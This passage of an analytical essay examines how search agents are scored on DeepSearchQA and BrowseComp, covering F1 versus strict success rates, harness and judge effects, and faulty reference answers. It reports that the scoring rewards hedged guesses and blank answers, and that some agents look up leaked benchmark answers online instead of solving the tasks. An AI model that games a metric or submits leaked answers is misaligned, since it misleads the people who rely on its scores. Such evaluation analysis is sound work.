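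The paper also describes a threshold in model size or computing power below which performance collapses. Claude 4.5 Opus was not a small model, so its size probably doesn't explain its 24.0% score. The harness may be a better explanation, since Li (2026), in *Reproduce Claude's agentic search benchmark scores in the Messages API*, attributes low scores in outside tests of Claude partly to how it was configured.

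Other reports also differ in which score they quote, so their results may not be directly comparable. Haas and Basu Mallick's announcement gives the agent's result simply as 66.1%, which is the success rate. EvalScope, a testing toolkit, uses F1 as the main score in its version of the benchmark, while OpenRouter counts an answer as correct only if it is complete and has no extras.

### Why GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro change places

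GPT-5 scores higher than Gemini 3 Pro on fully correct answers (59.4% to 56.6%) but lower on F1 (73.2% to 76.9%). Both models found every reference item on about 66% of the prompts (the sum of the first two columns in the table), but GPT-5 added extra items to fewer of those lists, so more of its answers were fully correct.

On the remaining third of the prompts, GPT-5 was more often fully incorrect (19.9% of all prompts, compared with 12.8% for Gemini), while Gemini more often returned part of the list. Those partial lists raised Gemini's F1 but not its success rate.

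The 2.8-point lead in fully correct answers could be chance, because the margin of error for the difference is about 4.6 points if the two results are treated as independent. The 7.1-point difference in fully incorrect answers is well outside its margin of 3.4 points. Gupta and colleagues give no margins for F1, but a rough estimate from the categories is 3.4 points for the difference, so Gemini's 3.6-point F1 lead is only just outside the margin.

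Gemini's results look better for someone who will correct and complete the list anyway, but someone who plans to use the list without checking it would have little reason to prefer either model.

### Prompts missing from the averages

The published percentages imply that most agents were scored on fewer than 900 prompts. The top agent's figures are consistent with 571 fully correct answers out of 864, and its published margin of error also fits 864 prompts better than 900. GPT-5 Pro's figures are consistent with 586 out of 899, and Claude 4.5 Opus's with 201 out of 837.

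A scoring rule probably explains the missing prompts. According to EvalScope's guide to DeepSearchQA, which follows the official starter code, the averages leave out empty answers and cases where the judge returned nothing usable. EvalScope reports the rates of these cases separately, but the paper's results table doesn't include them.

If all the missing prompts counted as failures, the top two would change places:

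| Agent | Success rate, as published (%) | Out of 900 (%) | F1, as published (%) | Out of 900 (%) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini Deep Research Agent | 66.1 | 63.4 | 81.9 | 78.6 |
| GPT-5 Pro, high | 65.2 | 65.1 | 79.0 | 78.9 |

Counting them this way would be too harsh if the judge caused the failures. But leaving out empty answers lets an agent raise its average by returning nothing on prompts it is likely to get wrong. If Google's agent had left half of its 86 fully incorrect answers blank, its F1 would have risen from 81.9% to 86.2%. AssistantBench scores a blank answer the same as a wrong one.

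### The gap between F1 and the success rate

The top agent's F1 is 15.8 points higher than its success rate. The whole gap comes from answers that earned partial credit:

F1 = share fully correct + share with partial credit × average partial credit

This agent received partial credit on 24.0% of its answers, averaging 0.66, which gives the 15.8 points. These included answers with missing items (13.7% of all prompts) and complete answers with extra items (10.3%).

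Gupta and colleagues call the gap the "Last Mile Problem", because agents find most of a list but miss a few obscure items or don't know when to stop. An average credit of 0.66 suggests that many answers were further from complete than that. If the complete lists with extras averaged 0.80, for example, the incomplete ones would have averaged only about 0.55. But many of the reference lists are short, and missing one item on a two-item list lowers F1 to 0.67.

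Short lists also help explain why the gap is much smaller than in WideSearch, where an agent can make an error in any of a table's hundreds of cells.

The size of the gap is a poor measure of how well an agent finishes its work. Claude 4.5 Haiku has the smallest gap in the results, 9.5 points, because it found nothing on 71% of the prompts. If it had found half the answers to each of those prompts, it would have been a better agent with a much larger gap.

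### Eight attempts at each prompt

The top agent's share of fully correct answers rose from 67.2% with one attempt per prompt to 74.5% with two, 81.7% with four and 85.7% with eight. Haas and Basu Mallick explain that the first figure differs slightly from the 66.1% in the main results because these Pass@N scores come from a subset of 200 prompts.

Gupta and colleagues present the rise as a benefit of more computing power. But Pass@8 needs only one of eight lists to be fully correct, and a user wouldn't know which one. The 85.7% is therefore an upper limit for a system that has to choose one of the eight lists.

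The agent tends to get the same result each time it attempts a given prompt. If every attempt at every prompt had the same 67.2% chance of success, two attempts would solve 89% of the prompts rather than 74.5%. The published figures imply that another attempt at the same prompt succeeds about 89% of the time after a success but only about 22% of the time after a failure, so running the agent again usually doesn't fix a failure. About 14% of the prompts remained unsolved after eight attempts, and some of those may have faulty reference answers.

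### No scores by field or kind of complexity

The paper does not give separate results for the 17 fields, the three kinds of complexity or the two answer types. Each prompt in the public data has a field label, so anyone with an agent's graded answers could calculate scores by field. But an average field has only 53 prompts, so a success rate of 66% would have a margin of error of about 13 points, and only large differences between fields would be informative. Some labels are also odd, such as health for a question about English water companies' discharge permits and history for one about fires in San Francisco.

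Scores by kind of complexity would be more useful to a developer, but the public data doesn't label prompts that way. Without such scores, nobody can tell from the results whether an agent mainly needs better searching, better handling of long documents or better reasoning. Gupta and colleagues instead describe three individual failures:

- Google's agent found the EU countries that met a prompt's conditions but estimated their freight tonnage instead of finding the figures, and ranked the countries wrongly.
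- GPT-5 Pro found a spreadsheet with airport data, reported that it couldn't open the file and stopped. Google's agent looked for other sources and got the answer partly right.
- GPT-5 Pro found the right list of botanists in an Oxford library's papers but failed to remove those who had held a certain professorship.

The spreadsheet failure is at least partly due to the harness, since a tool for opening such files might have prevented it. The paper classifies the botanist failure as not knowing when to stop searching, but the agent had found the right names and then filtered them incorrectly. Three examples are too few to show how common any of these problems are.

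A breakdown by answer type would also have been easy to publish and would help readers interpret F1. Only set-answer prompts can have partially correct answers, so the top agent must have returned an incomplete list on about 21% of them. The published figures don't show how often it got single answers right.

### When a guess raises F1

Gupta and colleagues write that F1 "strictly penalizes" agents that submit many guesses to raise their recall. Every wrong item does lower F1, but a guess also has a chance of being right.

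Suppose an agent has submitted s items, h of them correct, and the reference has g items. Its F1 is 2h/(s + g). The agent now considers adding a candidate that has a probability p of being correct. The size of the reference list stays the same, so the expected F1 becomes:

expected F1 = 2(h + p) / (s + g + 1)

This is higher than the current F1 if (h + p)(s + g) > h(s + g + 1), which simplifies to:

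p > h / (s + g) = F1 / 2

Adding a guess therefore raises expected F1 whenever its chance of being right is more than half the current F1. For an agent at 0.80, the threshold is 40%, so it can expect to gain from including some items that are probably wrong. For example, if 8 of its 10 submitted items are correct and the reference list has 10 items, one more correct item raises F1 to 0.86 and one more wrong item lowers it to 0.76.

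Lipton, Elkan and Naryanaswamy (2014), in *Thresholding Classifiers to Maximize F1 Score*, derived the same rule for programs that assign labels. If a program's probabilities are accurate, it gets the best F1 by accepting every label whose probability exceeds half the best achievable F1. Since F1 can't exceed 1, the threshold can't exceed 50%.

Weak agents have the most to gain from guessing, because the threshold for adding an answer is half the F1 score. At an F1 of 0.40, any candidate with more than a 20% chance of being correct is worth adding. Lipton and colleagues showed that a program with no useful information does best by accepting everything. Suppose a prompt asks which US states meet some condition, and ten do. An agent that picks ten states at random gets two right on average, for an F1 of 0.20. An agent that lists all 50 gets 2 × 10/(50 + 10), or 0.33.

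Submitting such a list does lower F1 sharply if the agent could have done better. An agent that knows nine of the ten states scores 0.95 by listing only those, and would lose most of that score by submitting all 50. F1 therefore discourages good agents from guessing indiscriminately, though every agent can still gain by guessing selectively.

Other measures that combine precision and recall have similar thresholds. *An interpretable alternative to the F1 measure* (2023) derives the same half-of-F1 rule and compares it with a measure based on the product of precision and recall. For that measure, the threshold is half the precision, so it can't exceed 50% either.

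Adding a doubtful candidate to an otherwise correct list raises the expected success rate only if the candidate is more likely right than wrong. When F1 is 0.80, for example, an agent tuned for F1 would include a candidate with a 45% chance of being right, while an agent tuned for the success rate would leave it out.

The category "correct with extraneous answers" is meant to reveal hedging, but an agent's share of responses in it can mislead. A response qualifies only if it includes every reference item, which weak agents rarely achieve. Claude 4.5 Haiku has the lowest share, 1.9%, but it found all the items on only 14.7% of the prompts, and 13% of those complete lists had extras. The rate for Google's agent was almost the same, 13.5%. Among complete lists, extras were most common for o3 Deep Research (21%) and least common for GPT-5 (10%).

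### "Brazil and Italy"

Gupta and colleagues state that F1 on single-answer prompts is always 1 or 0, but one of their own examples contradicts this. Asked who won the 1994 World Cup, an agent answers "Brazil and Italy", naming both finalists. They count this as a failure because the agent didn't commit to an answer. But precision is 1/2 and recall is 1, which gives an F1 of 0.67.

If the scoring program only applies the F1 formula, an agent can sometimes raise its expected score on a single-answer question by naming two candidates. If it assigns Brazil a 50% chance of being correct and Italy 40%, answering "Brazil" has an expected score of 0.50. Naming both gives it a 90% chance of scoring 0.67, for an expected score of 0.60. If the program instead treats two answers as a failure, naming both scores 0.

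The difference could affect the ranking. If an agent named both the right answer and a wrong one on 45 of the roughly 315 single-answer prompts, its overall F1 would be 3.3 points higher under the formula than under the stricter rule. That is more than the 2.9 points between the top two agents.

The paper doesn't explain how the program enforces the rule, and NVIDIA's formulas include no exception for single answers. NVIDIA's guide also describes a separate points scale, on which a complete answer with any number of extra items gets 75 out of 100. Both "Brazil and Italy" and the list of all 50 states would get 75 points.

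### When the reference list is incomplete

All these calculations count an item as wrong if it is missing from the reference answer. Suppose eight countries meet a prompt's conditions, but the reference lists only seven. An agent that finds all eight gets a precision of 7/8 and an F1 of 0.93, and its answer is classed as correct with extraneous answers, so the agent appears to be hedging. An agent that misses the same country as the annotators gets an F1 of 1.00 and counts as fully correct.

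Errors in the reference lists matter more as agents improve. If 3% of the lists lack an item, an agent that answers every prompt correctly would have a success rate of 97%, and the other 3% of its answers would look like guesses. The published results don't show how many of the top agent's 89 answers with extra items include an extra that belongs on the list.

Independent reviewers are better at catching wrong items than missing ones. A reviewer who checks the figures will probably notice a country that doesn't belong on a reference list. But reviewers who use the same search engine and stop at about the same point may all miss the same item, and their agreement makes the incomplete list look reliable.

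*CMASS* (2026), a set of tests for search agents that work with a fixed collection of documents, has stricter requirements for showing that a list is complete. The auditor can use a document that gives the whole list or its length, or check every member of a fixed group. Otherwise, the auditor must record a search that finds no further items and resolve every plausible candidate. A candidate can't be excluded just because no evidence about it was found, and even a thorough search doesn't prove that nothing is missing.

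Many DeepSearchQA prompts ask about countries, US states or the years in a short period, so a reviewer could check the answers by going through every member of a fixed group. For the measles prompt, that group would be the countries in the World Bank's data. A complete list is harder to establish when a prompt sets no such boundary. One prompt, for example, asks for all the drugs of a certain type that have kept their US approval since the 1900s and contain a particular chemical group. On prompts like this, a judge that sees only the reference answer can't tell whether an extra item is a guess or a correct answer that the reference missed.

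## Why the same model gets different scores on DeepSearchQA

In the first DeepSearchQA results, Gupta and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.5 an F1 of 40.2, about half the top agent's 81.9. By March 2026, Wizwand's leaderboard, *Deep Search Question Answering on Deep SearchQA*, listed the same model first, with a score of 80. AICybr's *The Definitive Kimi K2.5 Guide* (2026) gives 76.1 for a model identified only as "Claude 4.5".

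The higher figures for Opus 4.5 are second-hand, and the original test behind them is unconfirmed. Wizwand also seems to have mixed up two other models. It lists "GPT-5 High" at 79, but in the first results that was GPT-5 Pro's score, and GPT-5 scored 73.2. So "near 80" is only a rough guide to what Opus 4.5 can do.

Still, changing the test seems to have raised some models' scores and lowered others'. Gemini 3 Pro scored 76.9 in the first results, and AICybr lists Gemini 3 at 63.2. If both tables show F1 for the same Gemini model, it led Claude by 37 points in the first results and trailed it by 13 in AICybr's.

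Gupta and colleagues name the judge model but don't describe the tools Claude had when Kaggle ran the test. Half of Claude's answers contained no correct item, which one might expect from an agent that could hardly search.

Anthropic describes its set-up in the system card for Claude Opus 4.6. Its models could search the web and open pages, including from code, with the highest effort setting and up to 10 million tokens per task. The Gemini and GPT scores in the system card's chart came from Kaggle's runs, so the chart compares Claude models in a harness Anthropic chose with rival models in a harness it did not choose.

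### Anthropic's harness, part by part

In June 2026, Li, who works at Anthropic, published code for reproducing the company's scores. The accompanying guide explains why outsiders get lower scores for Claude than Anthropic does. The explanation suits the company, and the guide doesn't quantify the effect of any single part of the harness, but it describes the ways points are lost in enough detail for others to check them.

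Li says the biggest gain in efficiency comes from letting the model search from code. Claude writes a Python program that calls the search engine and the page reader, and only what the program prints goes back into the conversation. A single question can require more than 50 page visits. If each page had 10,000 tokens, reading 50 of them directly would use 500,000 tokens, half of the model's context window. An agent without this feature may fill its context window before it has checked every candidate.

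Two settings control how much work the model does. The published scores use the highest effort level, and the harness gives the model its total token budget (3 million in the guide) so that it doesn't stop too early, which lowers the score when the answer is a list.

When the conversation reaches 200,000 tokens, a separate call to the model replaces the history with a summary. The standard summary may leave out the question, and Li reports that the agent then often asks the user to repeat it, which scores zero. The harness therefore requires every summary to begin with the original question, word for word, and to repeat the instructions for the answer format. Most DeepSearchQA questions take fewer than 200,000 tokens, so the omission probably lowers scores only slightly here, unless a tester sets the limit much lower.

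Some failures are unrelated to the model's research. Anthropic's service can pause after a batch of searches and wait for the tester's program to send the conversation back. A program that mistook the pause for the end of the run would submit an unfinished answer. A brief overload can also make a question score zero, so Li raises the number of automatic retries from 2 to 20.

Rate limits on searching are harder to notice. When a tester exceeds them, the error message appears inside the search result, while the call to the model still returns a success status. The test can therefore finish with no visible error even though some of the agent's searches failed. The remedy is to run fewer questions at once, as retrying the whole call doesn't help.

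The harness then grades only the text the agent puts between two "result" tags. The full response may also mention candidates the agent considered and rejected. A judge that read all of it could count those as extra answers, or give credit for a correct item the agent had rejected.

Missing tags can also lower scores. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 reports that on another benchmark, DRACO, models working at high effort sometimes omitted the tags, and their complete reports were then scored as empty. Anthropic now has the model write its DRACO report to a file instead.

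One of Li's examples shows how much the score depends on the judge, even when the answer is tagged. The question asks which chief executive of the four largest US banks had held the job longest. Claude correctly answered Jamie Dimon, but between the tags it also named the other three chief executives and their starting dates. The judge gave full marks. If it had counted the other three names as extra answers, F1 would have been 2 × 1/(4 + 1), or 0.40.

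The guide demonstrates the harness on three fairly easy questions written for the demonstration, and all three scored 1.00. Li states that a run on all 900 prompts reproduces the published scores, but the guide doesn't include such a run. A full run costs a few hundred dollars, so an outsider could test the claim.

### One model in three of Anthropic's set-ups

Anthropic's results for Claude Opus 4.6 give some idea of how much the harness matters once an agent has good tools. The first two scores come from Anthropic's card for that model, and the third comes from a later rerun reported in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8.

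| Set-up for Claude Opus 4.6 | F1 (%) |
| --- | --- |
| A lead agent with sub-agents, summaries at 50,000 tokens | 92.5 |
| One agent, summaries at 50,000 tokens | 91.3 |
| One agent, 1 million tokens in total, no summaries | 88.7 |

(The first card calls the gain from sub-agents 1.4 points, but the two scores differ by 1.2.)

The smaller budget and the lack of summaries seem to have lowered the score by 2.6 points. Some of that difference may be luck, because 91.3% was the best score among several single-agent configurations, and Anthropic ran each one only once.

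The difference is still large enough to change a ranking. In the later set-up, Claude Opus 4.7 scored 89.4% and Opus 4.6 scored 88.7%. Someone who took each model's score from a different card could put Opus 4.6 almost 2 points ahead.

### Search budget matters more than search provider

In August 2026, OpenRouter separately tested two parts of the harness: the search provider and the number of turns the agent could take. OpenRouter sells access to the models and search services it compared. To isolate the effect of searching, it gave the agents only excerpts from search results, with no way to open a page or run code. The table shows the percentage of questions for which the agent gave a complete and correct list.

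| Model | Search provider | 1 turn | 5 turns | 25 turns |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 5 | Parallel | 34.8 | 58.0 | 77.0 |
| Claude Opus 5 | Perplexity | 38.9 | 64.7 | 76.5 |
| Claude Opus 5 | Exa | 33.3 | 55.8 | 70.5 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI | 45.0 | 67.0 | 75.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Parallel | 42.7 | 59.4 | 73.6 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Perplexity | 45.1 | 59.8 | 73.6 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Exa | 41.7 | 57.9 | 69.0 |
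| GPT-5.6 Luna | Perplexity | 38.0 | 60.0 | 73.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | Exa | 42.0 | 55.0 | 67.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | Parallel | 27.5 | 49.5 | 63.0 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | Perplexity | not listed | 56.0 | 69.0 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | Parallel | 22.0 | 51.5 | 64.0 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | Exa | not listed | 53.0 | 60.0 |

Going from 1 turn to 25 added 25 to 42 points, depending on the model and provider. At 25 turns, changing only the provider shifted the score by 6 to 10 points, and changing only the model shifted it by 8 to 14.

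The turn budget also changes which model scores higher. With a single turn, GPT-5.6 Sol beat Claude Opus 5 by 6 to 8 points on all three providers that both used. With 25 turns, Opus 5 was ahead on all three, by 1.5 to 3.4 points. Apparently, either Opus 5 makes better use of extra searches or Sol makes better use of the first one.

The number of questions varied from 100 to 900, so some of the smaller gaps mean little. For Sol, the gap between Parallel and Exa is 4.6 points on 900 questions each, just above the margin of error of about 4.2 if the results are independent. For Opus 5, the gap between Parallel and Exa is 6.5 points, with a margin of about 5.2. The half-point gap between Parallel and Perplexity for Opus 5 is no evidence of a difference, though Parallel cost about twice as much per question ($3.32 compared with $1.69).

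Opus 4.5 produced complete lists for 24.0% of prompts in Kaggle's test, a lower share than the much newer Opus 5 achieved with one turn. A tight search budget can give even a strong model a low score, but this comparison doesn't prove that Kaggle's harness restricted searching.

### Nine harnesses, two models

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *An End-to-End Agent Auditing Engine*, did the opposite, keeping the tools and limits the same and changing the framework, the ready-made software that supplies the prompts, runs the loop of reasoning and tool calls, and decides when to stop. They tested nine frameworks with both GPT-5.6 Sol and a weaker model, GLM-5.3. These are the F1 scores, in per cent.

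| Framework | GPT-5.6 Sol | GLM-5.3 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Smolagents | 56.6 | 38.5 |
| OpenAI Agents | 57.5 | 37.1 |
| Google ADK | 58.1 | 33.6 |
| LangGraph | 57.3 | 33.2 |
| Agno | 57.4 | 13.0 |
| CrewAI | 57.7 | 6.3 |
| AutoGen | 56.4 | 6.1 |
| Claude SDK | 57.0 | 6.1 |
| LlamaIndex | 57.5 | 5.8 |

GPT-5.6 Sol's scores varied by less than 2 points across frameworks, while GLM-5.3's varied by 33. With GLM-5.3, four frameworks scored between 33% and 39%, four scored about 6%, and only Agno fell in between. This gap looks more like a malfunction, such as tool calls in a format that the framework can't read, than a gradual loss of research skill. Wang and colleagues don't explain it. A tester who tried GLM-5.3 only in CrewAI might have concluded that the model was useless for research.

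The paper doesn't state how many DeepSearchQA questions each framework answered. Its software defaults to 40, but the actual number was probably much larger, since the scores from nine runs of 40 questions would normally differ by more than 2 points by chance alone.

The limits that all nine frameworks shared probably mattered a great deal, even for a strong model. Each agent had eight turns, and the software cut every tool result to 2,500 characters by default. A table of 200 countries with 20 characters per row has 4,000 characters, so the agent would see only about 60% of it.

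OpenRouter's results for the same model support this. With 25 turns, GPT-5.6 Sol produced complete lists for 69% to 75% of the questions. Each complete list earns an F1 of 1, so the average F1 can't be lower than the share of complete lists. The model's F1 in that test must therefore have been at least 11 points higher than in any of the nine frameworks, even though it could read only excerpts.

This also removes the apparent conflict with Anthropic's guide. Most of the parts that Li describes are tools, budgets and ways of handling long histories, while Wang and colleagues gave all nine frameworks the same tools and limits. Even so, the frameworks' token use on DeepSearchQA varied by nearly a factor of ten, while Sol's score barely changed.

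### F1 and complete lists under one name

OpenRouter's best result is 77.0%, for Claude Opus 5, while Anthropic reports 93.1% for the older Opus 4.8. OpenRouter counts only complete lists without extras, whereas Anthropic's figure is F1. When only complete lists without extras count, Opus 4.8 scored 84.8%, so about half of the 16-point gap comes from the choice of score. The other 8 points don't show that Opus 5 is worse, because the two models were tested in different harnesses.

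The stricter score gives no credit for an incomplete answer, as one of OpenRouter's examples shows. The question asks which universities appear near the top of three QS rankings for 2021, and the reference answer has five: Columbia, Harvard, Princeton, Stanford and Yale. The agent never searched separately for the US ranking and returned only Harvard and Yale. It scored 0, but its F1 would have been 2 × 2/(2 + 5), or 0.57.

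Both 77.0% and 93.1% are legitimate DeepSearchQA scores, but they use different scoring rules, so putting them in the same column of a table compares the rules as well as the models.

### Who judges the answers

The tests differ in several ways at once, including the judge.

| Test | Access to the web | Judge model | Main score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gupta and colleagues | Not described for Claude | Gemini 2.5 Flash | F1 |
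| OpenRouter | Search excerpts, up to 25 turns | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Complete lists |
| Wang and colleagues | Search and page reader, 8 turns | Not named | F1 |
| Li | Search and page reader called from code | Claude Opus 4.6 | F1 |

Li uses Claude Opus 4.6 to judge every model tested, because scores from different judges aren't comparable. This is sensible for comparing Claude models with one another, but the scores still can't be compared with Kaggle's, which came from a Google judge. Opus 4.6 also grades its own answers when it is the model being tested, so any bias toward its own style would raise its score.

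Changing the judge can move DRACO scores by 10 to 25 points without changing the systems' ranking, according to Anthropic. The effect should be smaller on DeepSearchQA, where the judge mostly matches names and numbers rather than assessing a long report. But even a small effect matters among the top scores. If two judges disagreed on 4% of the answers, and each disagreement changed F1 by 0.4 in the same direction, the benchmark score would move by 1.6 points. Having both judges grade the same answers would show how large the effect is.

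The tests also treat failed runs differently. OpenRouter scores empty and refused answers as zero, and Li recommends the same for runs that end in an error, whereas the official starter code leaves empty answers out of the average. Counting the 63 prompts that seem to be missing from Opus 4.5's result as zeros would lower its F1 only from 40.2% to 37.4%, so this rule explains little of the original discrepancy.

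*Bathys* (Chen, Yuan and colleagues, 2026), a report on two search agents, concludes that scores are comparable only when the search tools, budgets, context rules and judge are the same. Few published tables meet that standard. The table in *Bathys* takes most of the other models' scores from developers' reports, each with its own harness.

### What a point is worth near 95

The highest scores in Anthropic's cards come from one set-up, so they can at least be compared with one another. Anthropic published these percentages, with 95% margins, in May 2026, when Claude Mythos Preview was its most capable model.

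| Model | F1 | Fully correct | Correct with extras | Fully incorrect |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 94.4 ± 1.3 | 86.9 ± 2.2 | 4.7 ± 1.4 | 3.1 ± 1.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 93.1 ± 1.4 | 84.8 ± 2.4 | 4.3 ± 1.3 | 3.9 ± 1.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 89.4 ± 1.8 | 79.8 ± 2.6 | 3.6 ± 1.2 | 6.6 ± 1.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 88.7 ± 1.8 | 77.3 ± 2.7 | 5.7 ± 1.5 | 6.8 ± 1.6 |

The July card for Claude Opus 5 plots F1 against cost per question. Anthropic left DeepSearchQA out of the card's summary table, which includes two other search tests, BrowseComp and Humanity's Last Exam. The omission may be a sign that DeepSearchQA no longer separates the best models well.

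Mythos Preview's F1 is 1.3 points above Opus 4.8's, but the margin of error for that difference is about 1.9 points if the results are independent. The 0.7-point gap between Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.6 could also easily be due to chance. Only the 3.7-point gap between Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 is clearly larger than its margin of error, which is 2.3 points.

A benchmark would need about 3,300 questions to reduce the margin of error on the difference between two such models to 1 point. Comparing the models prompt by prompt would require fewer questions, but the card gives only totals.

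More questions wouldn't remove errors in the reference answers. Suppose 5% of the references are wrong, spread evenly over single answers and lists. An agent that is always right would score 0 on a wrong single answer and perhaps 0.8 on a list with one item missing. With 35% single answers, its F1 would be

100 − 5 × (0.35 × 1 + 0.65 × 0.2) = 97.6

Mythos Preview falls 5.6 points short of a perfect score. On these assumptions, even an agent that answered every question correctly would fall 2.4 points short. Nobody has published the real error rate, so a lead of a point or two could come from matching the annotators' mistakes as much as from better research.

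A model could also score higher if it has already seen the questions, which are public. OpenRouter warns that models may come to memorise them. Anthropic publishes lists of websites it blocked during Humanity's Last Exam and BrowseComp to keep agents away from leaked answers, but it publishes no such list for DeepSearchQA.

The rate of complete lists has more room for improvement than F1, since even Mythos Preview fails to produce a complete list for 13% of the prompts. The most useful prompts to examine may be the 3.1% of the benchmark, about 28 prompts, on which it found nothing correct, because they account for more than half of the F1 it lost. Some of these failures may come from faulty reference answers, so checking these prompts by hand would probably reveal more about the remaining differences between the models than another full run.

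## BrowseComp: leaked answers, wrong reference answers and a changing web

OpenAI released BrowseComp in April 2025 with 1,266 questions, each with one short answer that is hard to find but easy to check. A judge model marks the agent's answer right or wrong, so the score is a success rate. With only one answer per question, F1 on answer items would add almost nothing, as on WebWalkerQA.

Chen and colleagues, who trained two search agents called Bathys, made up a simple question of this kind. It asks for the release year of a film with three actors, each described only by a role in another film. The actors are Tom Hardy, Gary Oldman and Michael Caine. Any two of them have appeared together in several films, but only *The Dark Knight Rises* has all three, so the answer is 2012. Finding the answer requires identifying the actors and comparing their films, but checking it takes a minute. BrowseComp's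 questions involve much more obscure people and facts.

### From 2% to over 80%

The 2025 scores below come from OpenAI. The 2026 scores come from Anthropic, for Claude Opus 4.6, and from the Bathys report, which takes the other companies' figures from their own publications.

| Model or agent | Year | Success rate (%) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o, no web access | 2025 | 0.6 |
| GPT-4o with browsing | 2025 | 1.9 |
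| OpenAI Deep Research | 2025 | 51.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, several agents | 2026 | 86.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 2026 | 84.7 |
| GPT-5.5 | 2026 | 84.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 2026 | 84.3 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 2026 | 83.4 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 2026 | 83.2 |
| Bathys 27B | 2026 | 80.5 |
| Bathys 9B | 2026 | 66.5 |

The five models that scored between 83.2% and 84.7% are too close to rank. With 1,266 questions, the margin of error for the difference between two such scores is almost 3 points, and the harnesses differ as well.

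Bathys reviews its own work after each run and tries again if it finds a problem. Unlike Pass@N, this review doesn't use the reference answer, so a user could do the same. But the extra attempts make the comparison with single-run scores less fair.

### When the answer is already online

Questions from a public benchmark often end up on ordinary web pages because researchers quote them in papers and other people discuss them or upload copies of the data. BrowseComp's questions contain unusual combinations of facts, so an agent that searches for those facts may find a page about the benchmark. If the page includes the answer, the agent can submit it without solving the question, even if the model never saw the question in training.

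Some agents look up the benchmark itself instead of solving the task, as Kapoor and colleagues found on the Holistic Agent Leaderboard.

Anthropic corrected two of Claude Opus 4.6's BrowseComp scores because of this kind of problem. The single-agent score fell from 83.97% to 83.73%, and the multi-agent score fell from 86.81% to 86.57%. Each correction was three questions out of 1,266.

The effect of leaks on a score depends on two things:

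gain from leaks = share of questions with a leaked answer that the agent uses × share of those it would otherwise have got wrong

Leaked answers could add only a limited amount to Opus 4.6's score, because few questions were affected and a model that solves 84% of the benchmark would have solved many of them anyway. If an agent used leaked answers on 10% of the questions, and these were no harder than the rest, it would gain 1.6 points if its score would otherwise be 84%, and 8 points if it would otherwise be 20%. The real gain would probably be larger, because agents search longer when they are stuck and so have more chances to find a leaked answer.

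Leaks also matter more on small benchmarks. One leaked answer can add 0.08 percentage points to a score on BrowseComp, but 3 points on the 33 public tasks of AssistantBench. Reviewers can only correct for the leaks they notice, so the effect on Opus 4.6 could be somewhat larger than three questions.

To prevent leaks, the Bathys team blocked every page on Hugging Face, where researchers share data sets. Their filter also rejects searches and pages that name a benchmark, and removes results that repeat a test question or reveal its answer. A filter this broad could block some legitimate evidence, and teams that use different filters are running slightly different tests.

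### Answers from memory

A model's own knowledge now seems to matter much more than leaks found through search. *CMASS* tested GPT-6.1 Sol on 80 BrowseComp questions. It answered 42 (52.5%) without web access and 68 (85.0%) with a search tool. A smaller model, Qwen 3.5 9B, answered 4 without web access and 13 with search.

These 80 questions probably favour answering from memory, because the researchers kept only questions whose evidence they could find in ClimbMix, a collection of web text for training language models. The test also can't distinguish a model that has memorised the questions from one that knows the facts. Either way, a high score no longer means that the agent found most of the answers by searching.

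### Wrong and ambiguous reference answers

BrowseComp's question writers started from an answer and built a question around it, so they could check that the answer fit every clue but couldn't easily rule out other answers that also fit.

In OpenAI's own test, people tried 1,255 BrowseComp questions without AI help and gave up on 888. They answered the other 367, but 50 of those answers (14%) didn't match the reference. Many were presumably wrong, though some may have been valid alternatives.

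In November 2026, the Bathys team published a review of eight questions that had come up during judging. Two reference answers misspell a person's name. Five others differ from the agent's answer only in form, such as a fuller name for the same building. The eighth question has two valid answers. It describes an actor through five facts, including a school founded in the 1940s, and a second actor fits all five if an acting studio counts as a school.

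The team counted all the alternative answers as correct, which can change a score by at most 0.6 points. But they didn't check all 1,266 questions. A review that starts from an agent's answers will miss faulty questions where the agent found no answer or gave the same wrong answer as the reference.

When a reference answer is misspelled, the score for the correct spelling depends on the scoring rule. A judge model will usually accept it. Exact match gives it 0, and F1 on words gives it 0.50 if one word of a two-word name is misspelled in the reference. *CAFE* (2026), a paper on training search agents, uses exact match and F1 on a version of BrowseComp. Its small model got 7.7% on exact match and 10.6% on F1.

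Liang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *SearchAuditor*, came across more unfair failures while studying why agents fail. They ran eight models on samples from five benchmarks, including BrowseComp and DeepSearchQA. A judge model marked 1,674 of 3,288 answers wrong. Annotators then discarded 431 of those failures, about a quarter, for any of five reasons:

- The answer was acceptable and differed from the reference only in a name, unit, rounding or format.
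- The question was ambiguous, had several defensible answers or had an outdated reference answer.
- The record of the run was incomplete.
- The search tool or the web pages had failed, rather than the agent.
- No single mistake had caused the failure.

Only the first two mean that the benchmark or judge was at fault, so 431 is an upper limit on the unfair failures. If all 431 had been acceptable answers, the agents' combined success rate would have been 62% instead of 49%. The true rate is probably well below 62%, but the range is wide enough to affect comparisons between agents that are a few points apart.

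### What the CMASS audit changed

CMASS moves questions from four existing benchmarks to the ClimbMix collection. AI agents checked every clue against the documents and looked for alternative answers, and a human reviewer made the final decision. Of the 80 BrowseComp questions that passed, 37 needed no changes. The team reworded 15, removed a clue from 10, narrowed 17 and corrected a typo in one answer. One question, for example, originally called a former prime minister a head of state.

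Not all 43 changes correct errors in BrowseComp, since some clues were probably true but lacked evidence in ClimbMix. The audit still shows how much work it takes to confirm that a question has exactly one answer.

For the 71 questions from DeepSearchQA, CMASS reports two success rates. The strict one requires the complete list with no wrong items. The relaxed one also accepts an incomplete list if it has at least one item and no wrong ones.

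| Model | Strict (%) | Relaxed (%) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 90.1 | 93.0 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 38.0 | 53.5 |
| Qwen 3.5 9B | 39.4 | 53.5 |

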